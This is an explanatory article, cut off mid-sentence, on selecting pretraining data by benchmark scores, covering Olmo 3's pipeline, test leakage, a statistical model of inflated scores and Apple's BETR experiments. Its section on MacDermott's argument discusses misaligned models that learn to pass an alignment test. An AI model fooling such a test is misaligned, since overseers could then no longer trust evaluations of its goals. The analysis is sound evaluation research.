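# Choosing pretraining data by benchmark scores and what it does to the evaluations

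## How pretraining data is chosen and what a benchmark score is meant to show

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers can't use all the text they could collect, and much of it is junk, so they choose which documents to include and how often to repeat the good ones. This process is called data selection, and much of it relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Developers train models on different bodies of text and keep the text that produced the highest-scoring model.

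Developers also use benchmark scores to tell others what the finished model can do. If they chose the pretraining data because it raised a score, that score may have risen more than the ability it is meant to measure, even if the data contains no test questions.

### From web crawl to training mix

Pretraining data usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) put its size at around 250 billion pages in late 2023, with three to five billion more added each month. They treat data selection as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to build, from a raw pool, the dataset that makes the trained model do best on a given objective. On the statistical view they adopt, the ideal dataset matches the evaluation data as closely as possible. This is sensible when the evaluation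 reflects the work the model will actually be used for, but when the evaluation is a benchmark, it means fitting the training data to the benchmark.

Many developers keep their data pipelines private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, documents its full pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025). The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. The team then deduplicated these by deleting exact copies (67% of the pool), near-copies that differed only in a header or footer, and finally boilerplate passages that recurred across pages. About 9.7 billion documents remained, less than 4% of the original crawl.

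None of those steps consults a benchmark directly. The next ones come closer. A quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by their likeness to a chosen set of good examples, sorted the surviving pages into 20 bands of quality within each of 24 topics. The good examples were chat and instruction data plus answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply; the bad ones were ordinary web text. The team then had to settle the proportions, and here benchmarks took over:

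1. They trained many small models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens drawn in different proportions from the available sources. The rule of thumb was five models for every source or topic in play.
2. They scored each small model on a suite of benchmark questions. The measure was bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower is better.
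3. For each benchmark task they fitted a formula that predicts the score from the proportions.
4. They searched for the proportions with the best predicted average, on the condition that no source repeat more than about four to seven times.

*Olmix* (2026), which sets out the method in full, gives the formula for task *i* as c_i + exp(A_i · p), where p is the list of proportions and the constant c_i and the weights A_i come from the fit. The recipe therefore minimises the benchmark average.

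The winning mix heavily favoured science, mathematics and software pages. On models of 1 billion parameters, it improved the average by 0.056 bits per byte over the natural proportions, though results on 13 of the 54 tasks got slightly worse. When the team switched to benchmark suites that emphasised question answering, mathematics or code, the procedure produced mixes that favoured whichever the suite emphasised.

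Midtraining, a short stage of base-model training that follows pretraining and uses less data, chosen more carefully, relied on a more hands-on version of the same idea. To test a candidate dataset, the team took a partly trained model, trained it further on 5 billion tokens of the candidate mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared its scores with those of a model given 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, they tried 25 sources over 80 such runs and kept five. *Olmo 3* says the team held question-and-answer data back from the main pretraining stage partly because it tends to have an "outsized impact on evaluation results" and could confound comparisons between other sources.

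All of this relies on using small models to predict results for large ones. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable this is in *DataDecide* by training 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. When they used the ranking of corpora at 150 million parameters to predict which of two corpora would be better for the 1-billion-parameter model, they were right about 80% of the time. But "better" again meant higher accuracy on the same ten benchmarks, so the result shows that scores carry over from small models to larger ones, but not whether they carry over to anything outside those benchmarks.

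### From a score to an ability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. These problems are a sample from a much larger set that someone could have written, and the score is useful because it is supposed to indicate how well a model would do on the rest.

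Benchmarks are usually split into questions for training, validation (checking choices during development) and testing. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, has 1,119 for training, 299 for validation and 1,172 for testing. Developers may use the training questions however they like, but the test questions are reserved for scoring, and a model should never have seen them before. Web-scale pretraining has made this separation hard to verify. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that evaluators neither know nor control what a model saw in training.

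Here is an invented question in the style of ARC. *A glass bottle, filled to the brim with water and sealed, cracks overnight in a freezer. Why?* The options are that (A) glass gets heavier in the cold, (B) water expands as it freezes, (C) cold air leaks into the bottle, and (D) water dissolves glass.

Evaluators commonly pose such a question to a model in one of two ways. In multiple-choice scoring, the model is given the question and all four lettered options, and the evaluator checks whether it assigns the highest probability to the correct letter. In cloze scoring, the model is given only the question, and its choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Long answers are less probable merely because they are long, so evaluators usually correct for length, for instance by dividing the log-probability by the number of characters. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues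 (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such evaluations, explain that small base models need the cloze form. Picking a letter is an odd task for a model that has only learned to continue text, and small models tend to score at chance on it.

The choice of format can greatly change a model's score. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, scored 22 models by letter and by cloze on the same questions. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the average was 63.6% by letter and 40.1% by cloze. On HellaSwag, where the model must pick the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, it was 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by cloze. Since the models' knowledge was the same in both runs, a score reflects both what a model knows and how well it handles the format, and training can improve either one.

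Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. So the inference from score to ability is often weak even before anyone optimises for the score. The inference also requires that the model be no better prepared for the benchmark's questions than for others that could have been chosen, which the benchmark's makers can't enforce.

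### Four ways for a score to outrun the ability

In **exact leakage**, a web page contains the bottle question and its answer, the crawler collects the page, and the model memorizes it. A correct answer then reveals nothing about whether the model understands freezing. This still happens on a large scale. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test set, word for word and with correct answers, though none of these had appeared in the input. The paper recovered 96% of HumanEval (programming problems) and 85% of OpenBookQA (school science) from ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and none. When every recovered item was marked wrong, ERNIE's average over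 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. The copying is hard to dispute, but the correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items without having memorized them.

Decontamination, the removal of leaked test questions from training data, usually works by matching strings of words, so it can miss reworded questions. OpenAI's rule for GPT-3, for example, looked for shared runs of thirteen words. Suppose a benchmark asks why a full, sealed bottle of water cracks in the freezer, and a quiz site in the crawl asks why a full, capped jar breaks in the icebox and answers that ice takes up more room than the liquid did. The two items share no run of thirteen words, so the quiz item stays in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count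 a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, whatever the wording. They found that semantic duplicates were widespread in the training data of Olmo 3. They use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to a benchmark's unduplicated questions but not to related benchmarks.

The boundary is blurry. A plumber's page about pipes bursting in a frost teaches the same physics. Most people would call that page educational, and deleting it would be strange.

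**Training on the test task.** Now the developer adds a hundred thousand four-option science questions about magnets, tides and digestion, but none about ice. The model learns to answer with a letter and rule out silly options. It now gets the bottle question right, perhaps because it already knew about ice but had no practice showing it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) named this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and say it "is not a malpractice". They object that it distorts comparisons, because a model trained this way looks more able than one that wasn't, even if the two know the same things.

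**Benchmark-targeted selection.** In the last case, the developer chooses between two existing corpora, and nobody writes any questions. One corpus is rich in school worksheets and science explainers, the other in court records and angling forums. A small model trained on the first does better on the bottle question and similar questions, so the developer keeps the first. The finished model may well understand more science, but it may also have gained most on the topics and phrasings that school tests favour, and missed whatever the court records would have taught it. The score measures only the net result on the questions asked.

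This kind of selection can be deliberate or almost accidental. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, begins, "Every data selection method inherently has a target." The researchers made the target explicit by ranking web documents by their similarity to benchmark training questions. More often the target is implicit in a long series of comparisons like those behind Olmo 3.

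Selection can also bring in the other three. A procedure that keeps whatever raises the score should favour quiz pages, paraphrased test items and any verbatim copies that decontamination missed, even if no one intends it to. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make part of this point when they note that choosing pretraining data by benchmark results may amount to implicit training on the test task.

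Leakage and optimisation towards a benchmark need different remedies. Leakage puts test questions in the training data, where an auditor with access can find them and a developer can delete them. Optimisation can happen without any test questions in the data. Each document in the selected corpus may be unobjectionable, because the bias lies in the proportions of different kinds of documents. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the telltale sign of optimisation is a high score that fails to transfer to altered or newly written versions of the test.

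### An honest practice and a weaker measurement

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It would be unfair to treat this as an accusation against developers who select data by benchmark scores. They have to choose their text somehow, benchmarks are among the few cheap signals they have, and a corpus that raises scores on many tests has probably improved the model in ways users will notice. But selection makes it harder to infer ability from a score. Before selection, a high score on school science questions was evidence of scientific understanding because there was no particular reason for the model to be good at those questions and poor at others, and selecting data by the score creates such a reason. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems compare this to an exam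 for which the weaker student has prepared better, so that the marks no longer rank the students by ability.

A gain in a benchmark score divides into general gain, which carries over to other tests of the same ability, and specific gain, which doesn't. If nearly all of the gain is general, the worry has little practical importance and developers should keep choosing data this way. Measuring the specific part requires experiments that compare targeted benchmarks, which guided the choice of data, with untargeted ones, which didn't.

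It is unclear whether the effect extends to safety evaluations, where a misleading score does more harm. If it does, it may run in the opposite direction. A developer who filters out text on dangerous biology wants the model's score on a hazard test to fall, and the score could fall further than the model's knowledge does.

If choosing data by benchmark scores makes some of those scores misleading, holding some tasks out of the process may help. OLMo 2's developers kept some tasks out of all their development decisions, and in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) they urged others to do the same and to declare which tasks they held out. Whether that is enough depends partly on how closely the held-out tasks resemble those used to choose the data.

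## What happens to a score when it is used to choose the data

Suppose a developer trains a hundred small models, each on a different mix of text, scores them all on one science benchmark, and keeps the mix with the highest score. That score now overstates how good the mix is. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of the excess and suggests that testing on new questions would reveal little of it.

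### General gain, specific gain and luck

Take the average of the hundred mixes as the baseline. Each mix moves the score away from it by G + T + E, where

- G is the general gain;
- T is the specific gain, from a better fit to this one benchmark;
- E is noise from the finite set of test questions. A model that could answer 60% of all the questions the benchmark's makers might have written could easily get 62% of the ones they did write.

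New questions from the same makers would preserve G and T and remove E. A different benchmark of the same ability would preserve only G. (It has a T of its own, but nobody chose the mix for that, so it averages zero.)

Now assume that G, T and E are independent and that each is normally distributed across the candidate mixes. On average, the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies c(N) standard deviations above the mean. c(N) has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it: 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. For larger N, up to a hundred million, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates c(N) as (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)^4.

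Write S for a candidate's lead, G + T + E. The expected shares of G, T and E in that lead are proportional to their variances, so the expected general gain is S × Var(G)/Var(S). If the mixes hardly differ in G, then G can't be the reason one of them won. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this rule for a related problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 point for G and T and 0.5 points for E. The variances are then 1, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 2.25, so the standard deviation of the sum is 1.5 points. With a hundred candidates, the winner's expected lead is 2.51 × 1.5, or 3.8 points. G and T each account for 1/2.25 of that, about 1.7 points, and E for the remaining 0.4. So the developer sees an improvement of 3.8 points, but the improvement would be 3.3 points on new questions from the same benchmark and 1.7 points on a different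 benchmark of the same ability.

These numbers are illustrative, and only experiments can establish how large T is. The example still shows how a reasonable check for overfitting can mislead. More than half of the lead fails to carry over to the other benchmark, but new questions reveal only 0.4 points of the shortfall. A developer who tested on new questions would see a small drop and might well stop worrying.

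The result depends heavily on T, so the table varies T while keeping a hundred candidates and leaving G and E unchanged. When T and G are correlated, G's share of the lead becomes (Var(G) + Cov(G, T))/Var(S).

| Assumption about T | Lead on the benchmark | On new questions from it | On a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1, independent of G | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Standard deviation 0.2, independent | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
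| Standard deviation 2, independent | 5.7 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation 1, correlation with G of +0.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Standard deviation 1, correlation of −0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation 2, correlation of −0.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | −0.3 |

When T is small, the winning mix shows a smaller gain on the benchmark (2.8 points) but a larger improvement in science ability (2.2 points, up from 1.7). A large T therefore inflates the score and also leads the developer to pick worse mixes, because a mix can win by fitting the benchmark even when another would improve ability more.

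A positive correlation is plausible where the text that teaches science best also reads like an exam. Selection then works better than in the original example, though a gap of more than two points remains. A negative correlation could arise if quiz pages take the place of explanations. In the last row, the chosen mix scores 4.2 points above average but is slightly worse at science. This is probably uncommon, because it requires both a large T and a clearly negative correlation between T and G.

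### The winner's curse

E would lead us to overestimate the winner even if T were zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens in decisions generally. If you pick the option with the highest estimated value, you should expect to get less than the estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. If three options are equally good and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of one unit, the option with the highest estimate will look 0.85 units better than it is, on average. Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the example above, that means multiplying the winner's lead by 0.44 to estimate its general gain.

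The same effect is called the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the prize's value. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on public leaderboards. They drew smaller sets of tasks at random from a benchmark, re-ranked the models on each set, and measured how far each set's winner exceeded its own score on the full benchmark. They then rescaled the excess to the benchmark's full size. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, and the estimated inflation of that score was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

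Xu and colleagues note that keeping the questions private doesn't reduce this inflation, which comes from luck when there are too few questions. Under their approximation, halving the inflation takes four times as many tasks.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear example of how choosing the best score can inflate it. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers. The researchers entered the same model twice without telling the organisers, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. A developer who could publish the better rating and withdraw the other would gain 17 points without improving the model. Singh and colleagues also counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were all equally good, the highest rating would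 on average be two standard deviations too high by chance.

One guide to the size of E is the standard error of a benchmark score, which is 1.5 points for a model that gets about half of ARC-Challenge's 1,172 test questions right. Comparisons between candidates are less noisy than this suggests, since every candidate answers the same questions and an easy set raises all their scores. But if E did have a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the worked example, luck would make up 53% of the winner's lead. Averaging over many benchmarks makes E smaller.

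Training also adds noise to benchmark scores, separate from the noise due to the choice of questions. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a single run. This noise misleads the developer in the same way, because the final model comes from a new run, which won't repeat a lucky score. Using the 25 corpora that Magnusson and colleagues had compared, Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between models by the noise within a run for each benchmark. The higher this ratio, the more reliably small models tended to predict the ranking of large ones (a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks). Averaging the scores of several checkpoints improved the predictions.

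More questions and more checkpoints therefore shrink the noise, at a price. Neither does anything about T.

### How much of a lead is general?

Under this model, a second benchmark of the same ability can be used to estimate how much of the lead carries over. If the two benchmarks have equal variances and their specific gains are independent, the correlation between their scores across the candidate mixes equals Var(G)/Var(S), which is the share of the lead that carries over. In the worked example, it is 0.44.

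Published correlations are higher. The research organisation Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks it tracks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that about three quarters of a lead is general and developers have little to worry about.

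Estimates of how much general ability (G) contributes to differences in benchmark scores probably shouldn't be taken at face value when they come from released models. Those models differ enormously in size and age, and Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Models trained on a hundred different data mixes at equal compute differ far less in general ability, but there's no reason to think they differ correspondingly less in how well they fit a particular test. G's share is therefore likely to be smaller in comparisons of datasets than in comparisons of released models.

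Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, come closest to finding the three parts in real scores. They analysed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on six benchmarks, and compared six statistical structures that might explain them. They preferred the one with a general factor, a separate factor for each benchmark, and noise from individual questions. These match G, T and E only loosely, since a benchmark's own factor can include a real skill as well as fit to the benchmark. Ranking the models by the general factor alone left the overall order largely intact, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there. This is what one would expect if benchmark-specific gains and luck are concentrated among the top-scoring models, which are the ones a developer who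 selects by score ends up with.

The assumption of normal distributions may be the weakest part of the model. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect of selection depends heavily on how often the gap between measure and goal is extreme. If the gap is normally distributed, harder selection weakens the relationship between measure and goal only slowly. If it follows a power law, in which huge values are rare but not negligible, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top candidates.

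Leakage is an obvious source of huge values. Suppose each mix has a 1% chance of containing the test questions and gains 20 points if it does. A mix with the questions then beats every mix without them, regardless of how good it is at science. With a hundred candidates, the chance that at least one contains the questions is 63%, and the winner's expected general gain falls from 1.7 points to about 0.7.

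Experiments also give evidence that the simple model can fail. Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement and smaller ones as imperfect proxies for it. As they selected answers more strongly by a proxy's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Under the simple model, whose parts are independent and normal, it would have kept rising. In later experiments of this kind, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the true scores depart from a normal distribution, especially in the tails. Both studies concern single answers, and it's unclear how far the finding extends to datasets. In any case, a set of a hundred mixes rarely includes scores far into the tails.

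### One recipe in a hundred, or ten million documents

Selection pressure, c(N), measures how hard the search pushes the score up, and it grows very slowly with the number of candidates, N. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training about 60 small models for each comparison of data, for which c(N) is 2.3. According to *FastMix* (2026), the RegMix method uses 512, for which c(N) is 3.0. *Domain2Vec* (2025) skips most of the training and predicts the results of 100,000 mixes, for which c(N) would be about 4.4, although its target was the prediction error on a body of web text rather than a benchmark score. Even for ten billion candidates, c(N) is only 6.4.

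Ranking the ten billion or so documents in a pool like Olmo 3's applies vastly more pressure than choosing among a hundred recipes, because the developer makes a separate choice about each document and the effects add up. Picking a single winner out of ten billion would apply only about two and a half times as much pressure as picking one out of a hundred.

Suppose a developer will keep one million documents from a pool of ten million, and each document adds its own small amount to the benchmark score, with a standard deviation of *d* across documents. If the developer draws the million at random, high and low contributions nearly cancel out, and the average contribution varies from draw to draw by only about a thousandth of *d*. The best of a hundred such draws beats the pool's average by 0.0024*d*. If the developer instead ranks the documents by contribution and keeps the top tenth, their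 average beats the pool's by 1.75*d*, roughly 700 times as much.

The figure of 700 is too high because real recipes differ from one another more than random draws do. One might be full of court records and another full of worksheets. Ranking methods also can't measure exactly what each document contributes. But even if the scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with the true contributions, document ranking would still have about a 70-fold advantage in this example.

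The difference also shows in how much information passes from the benchmark into the data. Choosing one recipe out of a hundred conveys less than seven bits, while deciding which tenth of ten million documents to keep can convey more than four million bits. This is only a rough guide, and Gao and colleagues warn against using a related measure to compare different methods of optimisation.

A developer who ranks documents by their similarity to thousands of benchmark questions can select text that matches individual questions. For example, a page about burst pipes can be included because it resembles a single question about freezing water. Comparing recipes gives the developer only an average score over all the questions, and the developer can respond only by using more or less of an entire source, which makes it hard to select text relevant to a particular question.

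Document ranking can still be useful, because more selection pressure raises G as well as T. But similarity to benchmark questions seems a particularly good way to find T, so a developer who ranks by it may be raising T's share of the gain as well as the total gain. Apple's researchers have measured some of these effects directly.

### Choosing with a test and training against it

In 2025 the researcher Matt MacDermott argued that using a test to choose among models is very different from training a model to pass it. He was writing about alignment, or whether a model has the goals its developers intended.

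Suppose that 10% of a developer's training recipes produce aligned models, and that a test is right 90% of the time for both aligned and misaligned models. Suppose also that a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass. The developer trains a model with a randomly chosen recipe, tests it after training, and if it fails, discards it and tries another recipe. Of every hundred models trained this way, ten are aligned, and nine of those pass. The other ninety are misaligned, and nine of those also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

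If the developer instead penalises the model during training for failing the test, the easiest way for training to remove the penalty is probably to make the small change that fools the test. Nearly every model then passes, and the probability that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. MacDermott acknowledges that this half of the argument is a guess about how training behaves, whereas the 50% follows from Bayes' rule.

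His analogy is a person who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. She could stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed would probably speak French. But if she puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, the first person to succeed may have looked up the translation.

The arithmetic of G, T and E supports him. Choosing among finished candidates doesn't change the relation between score and ability. A mix with a lead of 3.8 points has an expected general gain of 1.7 whether the developer searched for it or found it by chance, so the developer can apply the discount. But training against the test creates new candidates, for which the old proportions no longer hold.

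The 50% depends heavily on the starting numbers. If only 1% of recipes give aligned models, and aligned models pass just twice as often as misaligned ones, then a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts this, and also that real developers don't choose recipes at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which is somewhat closer to training on the test, and a test can become less informative when they use it repeatedly.

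A published reply to MacDermott points out that his comparison holds fixed the share of models that are aligned, which training can change. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more likely aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. Training on the test may lower the second number but raise the first. Suppose it makes every model pass, so that passing is no evidence of alignment, but also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. A passing model then has a 60% chance of being aligned, which is higher than MacDermott's 50%.

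According to the reply, this could happen when a test is given early in training, while the model is still too weak to fool it, if the values the model acquires at that stage tend to persist. It could also happen when a developer can't afford to discard many runs. In MacDermott's example only 18% of models pass, so getting one that passes takes between five and six full training runs on average. The reply also objects that recipes from the same research community tend to succeed or fail together, so each failure is evidence against the others. It recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to learn which recipes to abandon.

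The reply's algebra is correct, but neither side offers an experiment, and nobody knows how often training on such a test would raise the share of aligned models. There is also a drawback, partly conceded in the reply. Once every model passes, the developer would need a different test to find out whether the share rose to 60% or stayed at 10%.

Gao and colleagues compared choosing the highest-scoring of many sampled answers with reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the proxy's score. For a given proxy score, the two methods gave fairly similar true scores. This also complicates the distinction between selecting by a score and training on it, since selection apparently offers less protection when it is strong enough. A developer who accepts the first model to clear a fixed bar stays in a range where they know the test's error rate, but one who takes the top candidate out of tens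 of thousands, as Gao and colleagues did in one experiment, does not.

Choosing pretraining data document by document falls between MacDermott's two cases, choosing and training. It resembles choosing because the developer can use only existing text and the benchmark never directly adjusts the model's weights. But the benchmark also influences millions of separate decisions, as it does in training, and the model then trains on a corpus that no one would ever have drawn by chance. MacDermott's 50% relies on a random draw from a known pool of recipes, and selecting documents this way doesn't make such a draw.

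The number of separate choices that depend on the benchmark is a better guide to where a method belongs than whether it uses gradients, the step-by-step adjustments by which models learn. *FastMix* uses gradients to tune the proportions of a mix with a single small model, but it adjusts only those proportions, so it is closer to choosing among recipes than to ranking documents. A developer choosing among a hundred recipes can estimate the discount from the variances and apply it. When ranking ten million documents, the developer can learn little about the resulting corpus from those variances and has to test the finished model on something that wasn't used in the ranking.

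## Aiming pretraining data at ten benchmarks: Apple's BETR experiments

In the 2025 paper *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Apple researchers ranked documents from two pools of web text by their similarity to questions from ten benchmarks. They trained models on the top tenth of the text and scored them on those ten benchmarks and 39 others. The models beat those trained with the best existing filters on the ten target benchmarks, but did worse on the other 39 than models trained with an ordinary quality filter. In one of the two pools, they did no better on the 39 than a model trained with no filter.

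### How the ranking works

The team's method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), starts from a pool of web documents and a set of benchmark questions with their answers. The team used more than 14,000 questions from the benchmarks' training sets, with an equal number from each benchmark.

1. They converted both kinds of text into vectors. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The team embedded each question together with its answer, and did the same for a sample of 10 million web documents, less than 0.1% of the pool.
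2. For each benchmark question, they ranked all 10 million documents by similarity to it. A document's score is the best rank it gets for any question.
3. They trained a classifier to tell the top 10% of the sample from the rest. They used fastText, a simple and very fast program that classifies a text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words.
4. They ran the classifier on the whole pool and kept the highest-scoring documents, up to 10% of all tokens.

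Because there were so many questions, a document reached the top 10% in step 2 only if it was among the closest 0.002% (200 out of 10 million documents) for at least one of them. Scoring each document by its single best match gave an average score of 62.2% on the ten benchmarks. The average fell to 58.2% when documents were scored by their average similarity to all the questions, and to 59.5% when each benchmark's questions were merged into a single average point.

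Comparing billions of documents with 14,000 questions would take too much computation, so step 3 uses a classifier to approximate the comparison. The classifier works only from vocabulary and phrasing and can't preserve which page matched which question, so the final selection reflects less detail about any single question than step 2 suggests. The classifier put 75.6% of documents on the correct side of the cutoff. Classifiers built on language models were right up to 82.4% of the time, but the data they selected was no better, and the team has no explanation for this.

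The team also tried the more obvious method of training fastText to tell benchmark questions from web pages and keeping the pages it mistook for questions. The classifier was 99.5% accurate, but training on the data it selected gave an average score of only 59.7%. The team guesses that the task was too easy for the classifier to learn anything useful.

### Gains on the targeted benchmarks

The team targeted ten benchmarks that researchers commonly use to compare datasets, and calls them Core. They include MMLU, HellaSwag and three sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ). PIQA tests knowledge of everyday physical tasks, and TriviaQA and WebQuestions test knowledge of facts. LAMBADA tests whether a model can follow a passage, and WinoGrande tests whether it can work out what a pronoun refers to.

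The experiments used two pools. DCLM-RefinedWeb has 24 trillion tokens of lightly filtered web text. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion come from web pages that a language model rephrased. In each pool, the team compared BETR with DCLM-Baseline and with no filtering. DCLM-Baseline is a leading quality classifier whose makers chose its examples of good text by testing candidates on benchmarks. In Nemotron-CC, the team also compared BETR with the subset that the pool's makers label high-quality.

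Apple's researchers trained 53 models, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, on each of 11 datasets and fitted curves that predict accuracy from training compute. They used the curves to calculate compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means that the baseline needs twice as much compute to reach the same score. BETR's multiplier over DCLM-Baseline was 1.8 in the first pool and 2.5 in the second. Its multiplier over the high-quality subset was 2.8 in the second pool, and its multiplier over no filtering was 4.7 in both pools.

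The team also trained larger models, with 7 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They scored these models also on the 39 other benchmarks, which they call Noncore. The table gives average accuracy.

| How the team chose the data | Core, DCLM-RefinedWeb | Noncore, DCLM-RefinedWeb | Core, Nemotron-CC | Noncore, Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| Nemotron-CC's high-quality subset | – | – | 65.7 | 47.7 |
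| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR aimed at Core | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| BETR aimed at Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

The 1.7-point lead over DCLM-Baseline on the Core benchmarks is too large to be luck. Across ten smaller-scale models that differed only in random starting point and data order, the Core average had a standard deviation of 0.24 points. If the larger models vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.34 points, a fifth of the lead.

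The lead is uneven, though. In DCLM-RefinedWeb, nearly three quarters of it comes from four benchmarks: TriviaQA (4.5 points), PIQA (2.9), HellaSwag (2.7) and ARC-Challenge (2.6). On MMLU, BETR is half a point behind. PIQA is an unusual case that shows how much the choice of target benchmarks can matter. Compared with no filter, DCLM-Baseline has a compute multiplier of 1.0 on PIQA, which means it saves no compute, while BETR aimed at Core has a multiplier of 9.7. BETR aimed at the Noncore benchmarks has a multiplier of 0.5, so its data needs twice as much compute as unfiltered text to reach the same PIQA score.

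### Thirty-nine other benchmarks

The Noncore benchmarks range from reading comprehension and law school admission questions to arithmetic and the interpretation of fables. The model aimed at Core scored 44.2 on them, 2.1 points below DCLM-Baseline. The team says its targeted models do well on the chosen tasks "at the cost of broader capabilities" and cites Goodhart's law.

That wording could mean that the model got worse at other things or only that it improved less, and the row for unfiltered data helps distinguish the two. In DCLM-RefinedWeb, the unfiltered model also scored 44.2, so discarding 90% of the text by its likeness to the Core benchmarks didn't change the Noncore average. An ordinary quality filter would have raised it by 2.1 points. In Nemotron-CC, targeting the Core benchmarks raised the average by 3.5 points, while DCLM-Baseline's filter raised it by 5.4. On average, then,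 the targeted model improved less on the Noncore benchmarks than it would have with an ordinary filter, but did no worse than with no filter.

In DCLM-RefinedWeb, the model aimed at Core outscored the unfiltered one in four of the team's five categories of Noncore benchmarks, by as much as 3.5 points. But in the fifth, symbolic problem solving, it scored 20.8 against the unfiltered model's 22.5. That category holds 15 of the 39 benchmarks, enough to cancel the other gains in the average. None of the Core benchmarks is devoted to arithmetic or formal logic, so the ranking was unlikely to favour text that teaches them.

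This complicates what the reversal means. Some of the lost ground is a real difference in abilities, since a model can be better at everyday reasoning and worse at sums, and that isn't a specific gain in the sense of the last section. A cleaner comparison uses different benchmarks of roughly the same ability:

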